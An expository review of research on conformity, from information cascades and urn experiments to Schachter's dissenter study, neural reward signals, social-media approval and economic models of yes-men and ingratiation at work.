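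Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then recalculated with the true reliabilities, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, most of them from the same experiments. When participants should have followed others, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and earned 87% of what the best choice would have earned them. When they should have followed their own signal, they did so 92% of the time and earned 93%. Still, the probability that their own signal was wrong had to reach about 61% before people were as likely to abandon it as to keep it. So the bias remains after the correction, but it costs people much less money than Weizsäcker thought. In another experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same three researchers found hardly any bias.

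If Carol's test is unfavourable, the odds are still 5 to 4 in favour of success, so there is a 56% chance that her test is wrong. By either estimate, that is too low to persuade the average participant, who in her place would have stuck with the test and voted no.

People might have good reasons to discount others' choices. They may doubt that the others were paying attention, or misjudge what a choice implies about the evidence behind it. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2022; revised January 2026) removed these reasons by giving people the evidence itself. In Chennai, India, 500 participants guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. Some drew two sets of balls themselves. Others drew one set while a partner drew the other, and the two could talk before guessing. Both partners earned the same from whichever guess the experimenters picked for payment, so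 neither could gain by hiding evidence.

Participants adjusted their guesses 54% less in response to balls their partner had drawn from an urn than to balls they had drawn themselves. Poor communication can't have been the main cause, because the gap was 87% when an experimenter told them exactly what their partner had drawn. In a second experiment, participants sat beside their partner and watched the balls come out of the urn, and the gap was still 41%. It was only 17% among 4,489 people in Britain and the United States who did a simpler version online. Most of these online participants said they had treated both sets of draws alike, but those who said so showed nearly the same gap as the others.

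In the online experiment, participants who clicked a button to produce their own draws favoured them over their partner's. When all the draws appeared on the screen without a click, the gap shrank to 4%, which could have been chance. People seem to give extra weight to evidence that they did something to obtain. A manager who has run her own market test may therefore overrate it even if she trusts her colleagues completely.

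Judging by these experiments, wanting to be right probably does not explain most excessive agreement. People who want an accurate answer tend to copy others too little when they have evidence of their own, although some copy too much when they underestimate how much others are repeating each other. However, participants in these games were choosing between urns and had no history with the people they were learning from. A new employee may well trust a respected colleague's advice more than a stranger's guess.

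### Copying the majority from one generation to the next

People learn many practices, such as how to prepare a food or when to plant, by copying people who learned them from others. *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (Henrich and Boyd, 1998) examines conformist transmission, a form of copying that gives the majority extra weight. If 60% of people follow a practice and each newcomer copies one person chosen at random, about 60% of the next generation will follow it too. Under conformist transmission, each newcomer has a more than 60% chance of adopting the practice, so its share might rise to 65%.

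Almost exactly this increase would occur if each newcomer looked at three people chosen at random and did what most of them do. The chance that at least two of the three follow the practice that 60% of people follow is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8%. Repeating the calculation gives 72% in the second generation, 80% in the third and 97% by the fifth, while a practice that starts at 40% falls to 3%. The rule spreads the majority's practice whether or not it is useful.

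Following the majority helps when something else has already made the useful practice common. In Henrich and Boyd's model, people live in groups whose surroundings favour one of two behaviours. They first copy members of the previous generation, then learn from imperfect evidence in their surroundings. Some people then migrate between groups, and those with the better behaviour are more likely to survive. As long as individual learning is better than guessing, the better behaviour tends to become the more common one. Migrants keep bringing in behaviour that suits somewhere else, but a newcomer who favours the majority is less likely to pick it up than one who copies a random person.

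The anthropologist John Tooby objected that this advantage should disappear when the surroundings change, because the newly useful behaviour would start out rare and a strong preference for the majority would keep it rare. This could happen under the simple rule. Suppose the change makes a behaviour nobody practises the best one. In each generation, some people discover it for themselves and the rest copy the previous generation.

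| Share who discover the new behaviour themselves | Others copy one person at random | Others copy the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | It never appears | It never appears |
| 5% | More than half practise it by generation 14 | It stalls at about 6% |
| 15% | More than half practise it by generation 5 | More than half practise it by generation 10 |

Copying the majority slows a group's adaptation to changed surroundings, and stops it if too few people find things out for themselves. A group made up only of copiers never adapts, whether or not they copy the majority, because nobody's behaviour depends on the surroundings. They can go on copying each other perfectly while the practice they share becomes less and less useful.

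Henrich and Boyd answered Tooby with computer simulations in which surroundings varied over time as well as from place to place. Natural selection set both how much people relied on copying and how strongly they favoured the majority. Conformist transmission still evolved under a wide range of conditions, wider than the range that favoured heavy reliance on copying. However much copying evolved, it always came with a strong preference for the majority. This result shows what selection would favour in a simplified world, but it doesn't establish that people have such a preference. The urn experiments, in which people gave others too little weight, are a reason for caution.

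### What the copier gains and the group loses

Copying saves effort because someone else has already worked out what to do. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an evolutionary model by John Conlisk in which people who put effort into finding the best choice coexist with imitators, who avoid that effort but are always a little out of date. Imitators do well as long as there are enough people worth imitating. But they add nothing to what the group knows, so if everyone imitated, they would have nothing to learn from one another.

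In a cascade, people who follow earlier votes make later voters less accurate, and this loss can be calculated. After two yes votes, Carol does best to vote yes whatever her test showed, which makes her right 71% of the time. Following her own test would make her right only 67% of the time, but if Dan knew she was doing this, he could learn from her vote. A third yes would raise the odds of success to 5 to 1, while a no would lower them to 5 to 4, close enough for his own test to decide. Overall, he would be right 76% of the time instead of 71%.

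Dan would gain exactly what Carol lost, which is 1/21, or just under five percentage points. Everyone who voted after him could gain at least as much. With ten managers still to vote, Carol's honesty would give them a combined gain of at least ten times her own loss. Economists call this effect on other people an externality. Carol has no reason to take it into account if she is judged only on her own vote, and still less if she also expects disapproval for voting no.

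In the laboratory, participants who trusted their own draw too much earned a little less, but their choices also revealed evidence that later participants could use and that a perfectly rational copier would not have revealed. In Chennai, underweighting a partner's evidence led to worse guesses without this benefit, because partners could share their evidence directly.

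## Approval and rejection, and what people learn from them

Asch told his confederates not to show surprise at a participant's answers, so his participants could only imagine how the group might react. In 1951, the psychologist Stanley Schachter reversed this arrangement by planting a dissenter in a group and observing how the majority reacted.

### A dissenter in the club

According to *Conformity and Deviance*, a textbook chapter on small groups, Schachter told participants that they were joining a club to discuss case studies, newspaper editorials, movies or radio. He filled the case-study and movie clubs with people who had said they were interested in those topics, and the other two with people who were not, so that some clubs would be closer-knit than others. At its first meeting, each club of eight to ten people read about Johnny Rocco, a juvenile delinquent guilty of a minor crime,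 and had 45 minutes to decide whether he should get counselling or go to jail. The task suited the case-study and editorial clubs but had nothing to do with movies or radio.

Three of the members were confederates. The "deviant" argued throughout for whatever the others most opposed, usually a long jail sentence. The "slider" started on the deviant's side and gradually moved to the group's view, while the "norm" agreed with the group all along. After the discussion, members nominated each other for committees and rated how much they wanted each person to stay in the club.

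Club members wanted the deviant in their group less than the other two, especially in the close-knit clubs. They also nominated him more often than chance would predict for the low-status correspondence committee, and less often for the prestigious executive committee. The slider did as well on every committee as the norm, who had agreed with the group throughout. The slider's early support for jail did him no harm once he had given it up, so a member who has spoken against the group can still regain its approval by yielding.

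Schachter also measured how much people talked to each confederate. He saw talk as an attempt to change someone's mind. As the group became more aware of the disagreement, he expected it to feel more pressure to persuade the deviant but less need for him. He thought the pressure would grow more and more slowly while the need shrank faster and faster, so talk directed at the deviant should rise and then fall.

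In Schachter's experiment, people eventually talked to the deviant less only in the case-study clubs, which were close-knit and had a relevant task. In most other cases, people talked to him more and more until the end. The radio clubs, which Schachter expected to talk to him least, talked to him more than any except the case-study clubs. Popular accounts often leave out these differences. For example, Macmillan Learning's *Mitt Romney and the Social Psychology of Dissent* describes the participants arguing with the deviant and eventually ignoring him, as if this had happened in all the clubs.

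Later studies found that what people say to a dissenter also changes. At first they try to convince him. When time runs short, they ask him to go along so that the group can finish, and if that fails, they often carry on as if he weren't there. In the terms used earlier, the group first seeks private acceptance, then settles for public compliance.

Wesselmann and colleagues (2014) repeated Schachter's experiment more than sixty years later. FORRT's *Deviation, rejection, and communication*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports mixed results. Participants again voted against the deviant, though the effect was smaller than in the original, and the pattern of talk tended in the same direction. But the deviant did not get worse committee assignments. So there is good evidence that groups like a persistent dissenter less, but weaker evidence that they give him worse jobs, which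 would matter more to someone deciding whether to speak up at work.

### When rejection makes people yield less

Being disliked should encourage people to conform only if they notice it and think agreeing will help. Experiments since the 1950s on whether rejected people try to ingratiate themselves have had mixed results. In *On the Social Influence of Emotions in Groups*, Heerdink, van Kleef and colleagues proposed that people interpret an angry response to their opinion as a sign that the group is about to reject them. Participants whose whole group was angry with them felt rejected, and they tended to conform if conforming could help them regain acceptance.

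In *Emotional reactions to deviance in groups*, Heerdink, van Kleef and colleagues (2015) tested how many angry group members it takes to make someone conform. They had 280 psychology students in Amsterdam take part in a simulated online discussion about how much of their reading should be journal articles rather than books. Each student learned that the two, three or four other members all held the opposite view, and then read a statement from each of them. The arguments were the same in every condition, but some members put them mildly and added a smiling emoticon, while others called the alternative ridiculous and added an angry face. The student then voted on a proposal that matched the group's view.

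In a second experiment, 217 students were each placed in a group with three other members, and some were told that the group would see their vote and that they would have to explain it. The percentages below combine the different group sizes in the first experiment, and the public and private votes in the second.

| Angry members | Voted with the group, first experiment | Voted with the group, second experiment |
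|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 57% |
| One | 45% | 55% |
| Two | 47% | 55% |
| Three | 46% | 46% |
| Four | 47% | |

Heerdink and colleagues report that conformity in their first experiment rose with the number of angry group members, but one angry member accounted for nearly all of the rise, and a second, third or fourth made little difference. In the second experiment, neither anger nor voting in public reliably affected how people voted, although 59% voted with the group in public and 49% in private.

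In both experiments, students felt somewhat more rejected with each extra angry group member. But those who felt more rejected were less likely to vote with the group, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that anger puts pressure on people to agree but also makes them feel rejected, which partly cancels out the pressure by giving them less reason to please the group. The psychologist Jack Brehm argued in the 1960s that people resist pressure when it threatens their freedom to choose, which would have a similar result.

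The evidence for this second effect is weaker than it looks, because the students voted before they said how rejected they felt. Some may have felt rejected because they had just voted against everyone else. In an exploratory analysis of the second experiment, feeling rejected went with more conformity only among students who disagreed mildly with the others and did not feel anonymous. This makes sense if people conform to be accepted again, since they must want to belong and the group must be able to see them conform. But Heerdink and colleagues looked for this pattern only after their main prediction had failed, so it needs a new test.

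If they are right, a group that wants agreement can lose it by being too harsh with people who disagree. A manager who expects fewer customers than her colleagues do may raise her forecast after one of them makes an irritated remark, because she still hopes to stay on good terms with them. But once she decides that they have rejected her for good, she gains nothing by agreeing.

### Punishing selfishness or punishing difference

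Schachter's deviant wanted to jail a boy for a minor crime, and he kept the group from agreeing. Members may have disliked him for being harsh or for delaying them, rather than for being different. The slider started with the same harsh view and was treated better, but he had dropped that view and let the group finish.

Economic games let researchers separate being different from doing harm. In a public goods game, each player chooses between something that benefits everyone and something that benefits only that player. Earlier studies found that people punished selfish players more when most others were generous. Some researchers concluded that people were punishing departures from the norm, but players usually paid for each person they punished, so punishing one selfish player cost less than punishing three.

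Bone, Silva and Raihani (2014), in *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties*, removed this difference in cost. Each of four players had a token to invest. A public investment paid 20 cents to every player, including the investor, while a private one paid 30 cents to the investor alone. Everyone would earn 80 cents if all four invested publicly and 30 if nobody did, but each player could always gain 10 cents by switching to a private investment. An observer could then pay 5 cents to take 15 cents from as many of the players as they liked. The 210 observers saw either one selfish player among three generous ones or the reverse.

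Participants punished 36% of the selfish players, whether selfishness was rare or common. They punished at most 2% of the generous players in either case, and never singled one out. When asked whom they would like to play with next, they rejected over three-quarters of selfish players, whether or not most of the group had been selfish. They may have been slightly less keen on generous players who were in the minority, but the evidence for this was weak.

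In *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) asked whether people do the same when they are players themselves. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. Each player gained 10 points if both cooperated and nothing if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player lost 10 points and the other gained 20. Participants could then give up to three of their points to take away ten times as many from their partner. They had a new partner in each round, which was actually a computer program. The researchers told some participants that most partners would cooperate and others that most would not. This was true in both cases, as 60% of partners behaved the way the participants had been told most would.

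Defectors in a mostly uncooperative population were much less likely to punish a partner who cooperated than cooperators in other populations were to punish a partner who defected. If people punish others for being different, the two rates should have been similar. Defectors also punished cooperative partners more when cooperation was common, even though cooperating was then normal. The majority did have some influence, because participants who had cooperated punished defection more when most partners were cooperative. Bone and colleagues had found no such difference, perhaps because their observers were not playing and had lost nothing to the selfish players.

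These two studies make it unlikely that people punish every departure from the majority. But they don't show that dissent is safe, because an opinion can harm other people's interests. A member who won't agree when the group needs a unanimous decision takes up everyone's time, and a forecast of 10,000 customers threatens a product that others have worked on. People with no stake in the outcome may easily tolerate the same opinion.

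### A learning signal in the brain

Whatever groups punish, someone who meets with disapproval may learn to avoid it without thinking it through. Reinforcement learning is learning from good and bad results by trial and error, and AI developers use a version of it to train models on human ratings. It relies on a prediction error, the difference between the reward a person expected and the one they got. In the simplest rule, the learner changes the expected value V of an option according to

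V ← V + α(r − V)

where r is the reward received and α, the learning rate, is how far a single result moves the estimate. If an option expected to pay 5 pays only 3, the prediction error is −2, and with a learning rate of 0.1 its value falls to 4.8.

Vasily Klucharev and colleagues proposed in 2009 that people learn to conform in this way, with the group's agreement as the reward. *The neuroscience of social conformity* (Stallen and Sanfey, 2015) reviews their experiment. Participants rated the attractiveness of women's faces in a brain scanner, and after each rating they saw what they were told was a group's average rating. When they later rated the faces again, their ratings had moved towards the group's.

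When participants learned that the group disagreed with them, they showed more activity in the rostral cingulate zone, which responds to conflict and unfavourable results, and less in the nucleus accumbens, which is associated with expecting a reward. Larger changes predicted that the participant would later move towards the group. Klucharev and colleagues interpreted this as a prediction error, meaning that disagreement was a worse result than the person expected and so weakened the opinion that led to it.

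A further experiment used magnetic pulses to temporarily reduce activity in the medial frontal cortex, which contains the conflict area, and participants then changed their ratings less. So this region seems to help cause the change. But it could do so by detecting any mismatch, unpleasant or not.

Measuring the change in ratings is also hard because people's ratings drift even when no one influences them. On a scale from 1 to 8, someone who gives a face an 8 can only learn that the group rated it the same or lower. If 8 was higher than she would usually rate that face, she will probably rate it lower next time anyway, and this will look like conformity. To allow for this, Overgaauw, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Mechanisms Involved in Social Conformity and Psychopathic Traits*, had 32 people rate the faces twice without seeing any group opinion.

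In their main experiment, the researchers scanned 42 women's brains while the women rated how trustworthy 120 faces looked. Half had scored high on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits and half low, and the researchers expected the high scorers to conform less. High and low scorers conformed to a similar extent, and in both, the nucleus accumbens was more active when the group agreed with them. The link between agreement and activity in this area appeared again with a different kind of judgement.

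The meaning of the activity is less clear. The nucleus accumbens is part of the ventral striatum, which responds to rewards but also to new and unpleasant things. It is even active when people imitate simple movements. Levorsen and colleagues (2021) looked for a brain signal shared by social and ordinary rewards and did not find one. Stallen and Sanfey had already warned that nobody knew whether disagreement triggers the dopamine signals for errors in predicting a reward.

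People might also conform because disagreement is unpleasant, even if agreement isn't pleasant. In a study by Gregory Berns and colleagues, participants decided whether two abstract figures were the same shape after one had been rotated, and sometimes saw wrong answers from other people or from a computer. Disagreeing with people activated the amygdala, an area involved in learning to avoid unpleasant things, but disagreeing with the computer did not. Escaping discomfort and seeking a reward would both make people agree more, and the two may be hard to tell apart in a brain scan.

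### What agreement is worth in money

People's behaviour may show better than their brain activity whether they value agreement for its own sake. Mistry and Liljeholm (2019), in *The Expression and Transfer of Valence Associated with Social Conformity*, tested whether people would give up money for agreement. They taught 30 students how often each of six slots paid an imaginary dollar, then had them choose between pairs of slots. Under each pair, the screen showed which slot each of six previous players had supposedly chosen, and at least five of the six always agreed.

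When both slots paid equally well, students chose the majority's slot 66% of the time. When one paid less, they chose it more often if the majority had done so. Mistry and Liljeholm estimated how much agreement was worth to each student by adding it to the expected payoff:

value = m + wc

where m is the expected money, c is the share of previous players who chose the slot, and w is the value of having everyone on one's side. If a student is indifferent between a slot worth 20 cents that everyone chose and one worth 80 cents that nobody chose, her w is 60 cents. The average was 39 cents, though it varied a great deal from person to person.

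In a second experiment, another 30 students watched named players who always sided with the majority or always went against it. The students rated the conformists' likability at 6 to 7 out of 10 on average, and the dissenters' at just under 4. When they later chose between unfamiliar slots, they followed a conformist's choice over a dissenter's 69% of the time if both players had earned the same amount.

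These results fit the idea that agreement is rewarding, and that this makes people who agree more likeable. But the money was imaginary, and students did not see what the slots paid while choosing. Although they knew the odds well, they may still have suspected that the majority knew something they didn't. They may also have liked the conformists for seeming sensible.

### Reward or imitation?

Liljeholm's laboratory has since reported evidence against its earlier explanation. In *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, Mauter and Liljeholm (2026) had 359 people play online in real groups of three. In each of 120 gambling rounds, all three players saw the same two abstract shapes and picked one without knowing the others' choices. The screen then showed everyone's choice and what each shape had paid. The researchers then cut the lower payoff to zero to emphasise the result, so a player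 either won or got nothing. Players received their earnings from three randomly chosen rounds, up to $10.

Both shapes in a round had the same payout odds, averaging either $4.50 or $2.00. The other players had no special knowledge, and everyone immediately saw what both shapes had paid, so a player had no good reason to treat the others' choices as evidence.

Mauter and Liljeholm compared three rules a player might use to learn a shape's value. In these rules, m is the money the shape paid, and c is the number of other players (0 to 2) who picked it.

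| What the player learns from | Change in the shape's value |
|---|---|
| Money only | α(m − V) |
| Money, with agreement as an extra reward | α(m + γc − V) |
| Money, with a separate tendency to copy | α(m − M) + β(c − C) |

In the second rule, γ is how much the player enjoys each person's agreement. In the third, M and C are the money and agreement the player has come to expect from the shape, and β is how strongly she copies. Copying here is a habit of doing what others did, whether or not it feels good.

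An example with invented numbers shows why the two social rules are hard to tell apart. A player expects $2 from a shape. She and both other players pick it, and she gets nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, the money-only rule lowers the shape's value by 0.20. If each person's agreement is worth 50 cents to her, the social-reward rule lowers it by 0.1 × (0 + 1 − 2), or 0.10. The copying rule also lowers it by 0.10 if she expected one other player to agree and β is 0.1, because the missing money subtracts 0.20 and the extra agreement adds 0.10. She is therefore equally willing to choose the shape again under either social rule.

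Players conformed. After a shape had lost, those in the first study were about eight percentage points more likely to choose it again if everyone had picked it than if they had picked it alone. The money-only rule can't explain this. The copying rule fitted players' choices better than the social-reward rule in both of the study's experiments, but such comparisons depend on the exact form of the equations, so Mauter and Liljeholm added a more direct test.

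After each round, the background of both shapes turned a colour that depended on what had happened. For example, one colour always followed a win when everyone had agreed, and another followed a win when the player had been alone in their choice. Things that accompany a reward tend to become attractive themselves, as a casino chip does because it can be exchanged for money. If agreement feels like a reward, the colours that go with it should become more attractive too. A tendency to copy does not predict this effect, because both shapes had the same background, so nobody had chosen a colour that the player could imitate.

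Players rated how pleasant the colours were before and after the game. They also chose between new options in 30 extra rounds without feedback, and in some of these rounds the options differed only in colour. In both experiments, players showed no preference for colours that had gone with agreement, whether they had won or lost with them, and agreement didn't raise their ratings of a colour. Money did affect the ratings in the first experiment, where players came to find the winning colours more pleasant than the losing ones.

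This is evidence against agreement being felt as a reward, but its strength depends on how well players' colour preferences could reveal a small reward. Even winning several dollars made a colour only slightly more attractive. In the second experiment, players preferred winning colours to losing ones only when they had been alone in their choice, and showed no preference when everyone had agreed. The test could therefore easily have missed a milder pleasure in agreeing.

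Mauter and Liljeholm suspect that players enjoyed being right, but less so when everyone else won too. If so, agreement could have been pleasant in itself but made winning less satisfying, and the two effects might have cancelled out. But that would not explain why agreement did not make the losing colours more attractive either.

They also tested a rule that combined copying with social reward. Their measure of fit, the Akaike information criterion, penalises a rule by two points for each extra quantity that must be estimated, because a more flexible rule always fits the data at least as well. Copying alone scored better for 279 of the 359 players. But the average difference was less than two points, so adding social reward improved the fit slightly, though not enough to justify the extra complexity.

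Half of the 240 players in the second experiment gambled for a charity of their choice. Mauter and Liljeholm expected agreement to matter more to these players, because people feel strong peer pressure about giving, but the players' choices followed the same pattern. However, their ratings of the colours did not depend consistently on money either, so the ratings are weak evidence of how much agreement mattered to them.

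The researchers did not preregister their analysis plan. Their study is still a better test than the 2019 experiments, with more people, real money and no false information about other players' choices. It also made it much harder for players to mistake agreement for evidence. The results suggest that people can conform without finding agreement pleasant. They don't show how people would respond to actual approval, because nobody in these games praised anyone for agreeing or got angry with anyone for disagreeing.

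### Likes and shares

On social media, researchers can measure approval by counting likes and shares. Brady and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. Users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again later. This alone doesn't show that the feedback caused the later outrage, because a scandal could make outrage more popular one day and give people more to be outraged about the next. But two experiments with 240 participants in total also found that positive feedback increased outrage.

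The users also learned from what others around them posted. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, likes and shares had less effect on whether someone expressed it. Users there could already see what their audience approved of, so they learned little from another like. Approval therefore seems to work partly by informing people of a group's norms.

Lindström and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, studied when people post rather than what they say. Across over a million posts, more than 4,000 users timed their posts much as a reward-learning model predicts, posting sooner when they had been getting likes at a higher rate. An experiment with 176 people confirmed that likes affected how they posted. This supports the idea that likes act as rewards, but someone can post more often without changing any opinion to suit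 the audience.

Approval can also change people's private opinions, though not always in the way a simple reward would. In a laboratory experiment by Sarközi and colleagues, feedback on participants' opinions had lasting effects on their private views, even though it was anonymous and carried no penalty. Mixed support and rejection changed opinions most. If approval simply strengthened an opinion and disapproval weakened it, consistent feedback should have had the larger effect.

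Someone can learn to say what gets likes without enjoying agreeing with others, just as a salesperson can learn which pitch works without believing it. Approval can reinforce what people say as long as they value something it brings, such as attention, friendship or a superior's favour. The social media studies support the idea that people learn this way. The claim that agreement is rewarding in itself, even when nobody responds to it, is much less certain, and Mauter and Liljeholm's results count against it.

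People may conform in private, where no one is there to approve, because they enjoy agreeing, have a habit of copying, or think the others may be right. Private conformity therefore doesn't prove that people have a built-in pleasure in agreeing. Mauter and Liljeholm suggest a possible way to distinguish this pleasure from a habit of copying. Depression and some other psychiatric conditions change how strongly people respond to rewards. If people conform because agreement is pleasant, those who respond less to rewards should conform less, whereas a habit of copying might not change.

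## Agreeing with people who control rewards

In Mauter and Liljeholm's gambling games, nobody could pay a player for agreeing. At work, one person often decides who gets a raise or a promotion, so employees have a practical reason to want that person to like them. Ingratiation means using flattery, favours or agreement to make oneself liked. Opinion conformity is a form of ingratiation in which someone voices the listener's own opinion, as when an employee claims to share his manager's doubts about a supplier.

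*The Other Pathway to the Boardroom* (Westphal and Stern, 2006) gives two main reasons why agreeing with people who control rewards should work. People tend to like those who share their attitudes. Agreement also indirectly compliments the listener's judgement, and people often feel they owe something in return for a compliment.

Both reasons depend on the listener's feelings. But a manager who wants only the truth and does not care how much she likes her staff can still end up paying them to agree with her.

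### Paying for a report that nobody can check

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers may conform to a supervisor's opinion because of how the firm motivates them to work hard. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a blog post about his paper, explains the basic model. A manager needs to estimate some number. A worker can research it, and the harder he works, the more accurate his finding. The manager also has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can only pay the worker for coming close to her estimate, which gives him a reason to find out what she thinks.

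The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Prendergast. A manager privately estimates how many customers a new product will attract and asks an analyst to investigate the same question. With customers counted in thousands, the analyst's finding has a variance (average squared error) of 1, and the manager's estimate has a variance of 3. Their errors are independent, and neither knows anything else about the market. The manager offers the analyst a bonus but deducts $100 times the squared gap between his report and her estimate, so a gap of 2,000 customers costs him $400.

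If the analyst has no idea what the manager thinks, his own finding is also his best guess at her estimate. Reporting it costs him 100 × (1 + 3) = $400 on average. Careless research with a variance of 4 would cost him 100 × (4 + 3) = $700. He therefore does best by working carefully and telling the truth, which is what the manager wants.

Now suppose the analyst finds 10 and then overhears a remark suggesting that the manager's estimate is about 16. The remark is an imperfect guide to her estimate, with a variance of 2. His own finding is also a guide to it, since both of them are estimating the same number, but with a variance of 1 + 3 = 4. His best guess at her estimate weights each figure by one over its variance:

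(10 × 1/4 + 16 × 1/2) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 14

His best guess at the true number of customers is lower. As a guide to the market, the remark has a variance of 3 + 2 = 5, while his own finding has a variance of 1:

(10 × 1 + 16 × 1/5) / (1 + 1/5) = 11

| He reports | Meaning of the figure | Average deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | His own finding | $1,733 |
| 11 | His best guess at the true number | $1,033 |
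| 14 | His best guess at the manager's estimate | $133 |
| 16 | The figure he overheard | $533 |

Moving from 10 to 11 would be reasonable even if he cared only about the truth, because the manager may know something. He moves from 11 to 14 for the money. He stops short of 16 because the remark may have misled him, and his research is also some evidence of what she is likely to have found.

The manager ends up less well informed. Without the analyst's report, her typical error (the square root of the variance) is about 1,730 customers, and an honest report of his finding would cut it to about 870. If she knows exactly how he shades his reports, she can try to recover his finding by taking three times his report minus twice her own estimate, but the result also includes twice the error in the remark. It has a variance of 1 + 4 × 2 = 9, and using it cuts her typical error only to 1,500. The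 analyst also has less reason to do the research, because once he has heard the remark, careful work saves him an average of $22, compared with $300 before.

A flat wage would remove a worker's reason to shade his report, but also his financial reason to do any research. Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to give up incentive pay so that workers stay honest, and that the wish to conform probably leads firms to centralise decisions more. The same problem can arise whenever someone rates work she cannot check, including an AI system's answers.

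Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, makes the worker both do the research and report it truthfully, so firms don't have to choose between effort and honesty. If they are right, yes-men result from poorly designed rewards and are not inevitable when nobody can check the facts. This is a good answer to Prendergast's theory, but it probably doesn't help an employee whose manager sets his bonus from a general impression of his work.

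Overcoming Bias raises a different objection, that the manager in the model should hide her opinion until the report is in, whereas real managers with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests that such managers want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. In the second case, a manager would gain from agreement even if she learned nothing from it. The post offers no evidence for either explanation, but the objection seems right. Some managers probably reward agreement deliberately, and Prendergast's model explains only why they might do so by accident.

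The reward for agreeing also depends on what information emerges later. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins model employees who compete for a promotion by making investment decisions. These employees become yes-men when their supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little new information arrives afterwards. The economist Andrea Prat shows that an employer can be worse off for observing an expert's actions, because the expert then does what a good expert would be expected to do. Observing the consequences of those actions does not have this drawback.

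Some workers may gain by disagreeing. Kim and Ryu point out in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that a worker may disobey an instruction so that others will think he is able, if he alone knows how good his information is. An analyst who reports 10 to a manager who believes 16 will look either careless or unusually well informed, but under Prendergast's pay scheme he loses money either way.

### An experiment with opinions and pay

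Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2014), in *Ingratiation*, tested whether agreement is rewarded when it carries no useful information. They recruited 500 engineering and business students in Lyon for a series of treatments. The students first rated a painting, a piece of reggae music, a proposal for a carbon tax and a proposal to give illegal immigrants legal status, each from 1 to 100.

The researchers then put the students in groups of four, with one manager and three workers. In each round, the workers learned the manager's opinion on one of the four topics and answered two general-knowledge questions. The manager had to give 10 points to one worker and 5 to each of the others, and 18 points were worth one euro. Before deciding, she could look at the workers' scores and opinions for free. She earned 12 points whatever she chose. The groups changed after every round, so nobody could return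 a favour.

In the Baseline treatment, workers could not change their original opinions. In the Ingratiation treatment, they could privately change their opinions before the manager saw them. She knew they could do this, but not whether they had. Workers in the Random treatment could also change their opinions, but the 10 points were awarded at random, so agreeing with the manager could not earn them anything.

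The table covers decisions by workers whose original opinion differed from the manager's. The last row leaves out workers who moved away from her.

| | Ingratiation | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Moved closer to the manager's opinion | 56.6% | 31.6% |
| Matched it exactly (included above) | 11.2% | 4.6% |
| Kept the same distance | 37.2% | 60.0% |
| Moved further away | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| Average share of the gap closed | 42% | 19% |

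Robin and colleagues describe most of the conformity as strategic, but that depends on the measure. Nearly a third of workers moved closer even when they had nothing to gain, so the chance of a reward explains only about 25 of the 56.6 percentage points, or less than half. It explains slightly more than half of the average distance moved. The rest could come from a liking for agreement, a habit of copying or uncertainty, since few people can be sure whether to rate reggae 60 or 70.

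Workers were less likely to move toward the manager's opinion if they had said at the start that their own opinion mattered to them. Workers were more likely to move on immigration, especially if they were more conservative than the manager. Robin and colleagues suggest that these workers feared a penalty for holding an unpopular view. But the same pattern appeared in the Random treatment, where the manager had no control over anyone's pay. This fits a wish to avoid looking bad better than a fear of losing money.

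Managers favoured workers who agreed with them. In the Baseline treatment, having the opinion closest to the manager's of the three raised a worker's chance of getting the 10 points by 22.5 percentage points, while having the best quiz score raised it by 31.8. When managers knew that workers could change their opinions, the effect of the closest opinion fell to 9.7 points, while that of the best score was 34.7. Suspicion therefore cut the reward for agreement by more than half, leaving it worth about half a point per round, or roughly three euro cents.

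Robin and colleagues could estimate the preferences of 71 of the managers. About half of these rewarded agreement, although they had no instruction to do so and nothing to gain from it. Eleven responded only to opinions, 24 to both opinions and scores, 21 only to scores, and 15 to neither.

The researchers then tried to discourage ingratiation by charging workers one point for changing an opinion. The share who moved closer fell from 57% to 30%, and in the Random treatment it fell from 32% to 4%. Robin and colleagues conclude that a cost reduces ingratiation. However, the difference between the two treatments was about 25 percentage points without the fee and 26 with it. If that difference measures strategic agreement, the fee deterred people who were agreeing for no reward but had little effect on those who hoped to gain.

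In other sessions, managers received 10 points plus half a point for each correct answer their workers gave. These managers attended more to quiz scores, but they did not clearly reward agreement any less, and 59% of workers still moved towards the manager's opinion. Robin and colleagues suggest that incentive pay for managers can reduce ingratiation by employees. Their results support this for the managers' choices but not for the workers' behaviour. The incentive was also weak, because managers chose after the quiz was over, so rewarding the best worker could not raise their own pay.

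In Prendergast's model, a manager wants a fact she cannot check, so she pays employees for reports close to her own view. This experiment does not test that model, because there is no correct opinion of a painting. The students who acted as managers seem simply to have preferred people who thought as they did. In a real firm, managers could reward agreement for both reasons, and an employee deciding what to say would not need to know which one applied.

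### When the listener sees through it

Participants in that experiment were strangers playing for cents. In *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon (1996) pooled 69 studies covering many kinds of ingratiation. He found a small positive effect on ratings of performance and a significantly larger one on liking. A manager can like an employee more for agreeing with her and still notice that his work is late.

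The small effect on performance ratings may understate how much ingratiation helps a career. Westphal and Stern conclude from their review of the research that ingratiation affects outcomes such as recommendations for promotion more consistently than it affects judgements of competence. People often recommend colleagues they like and trust, not only those whose work they rate most highly.

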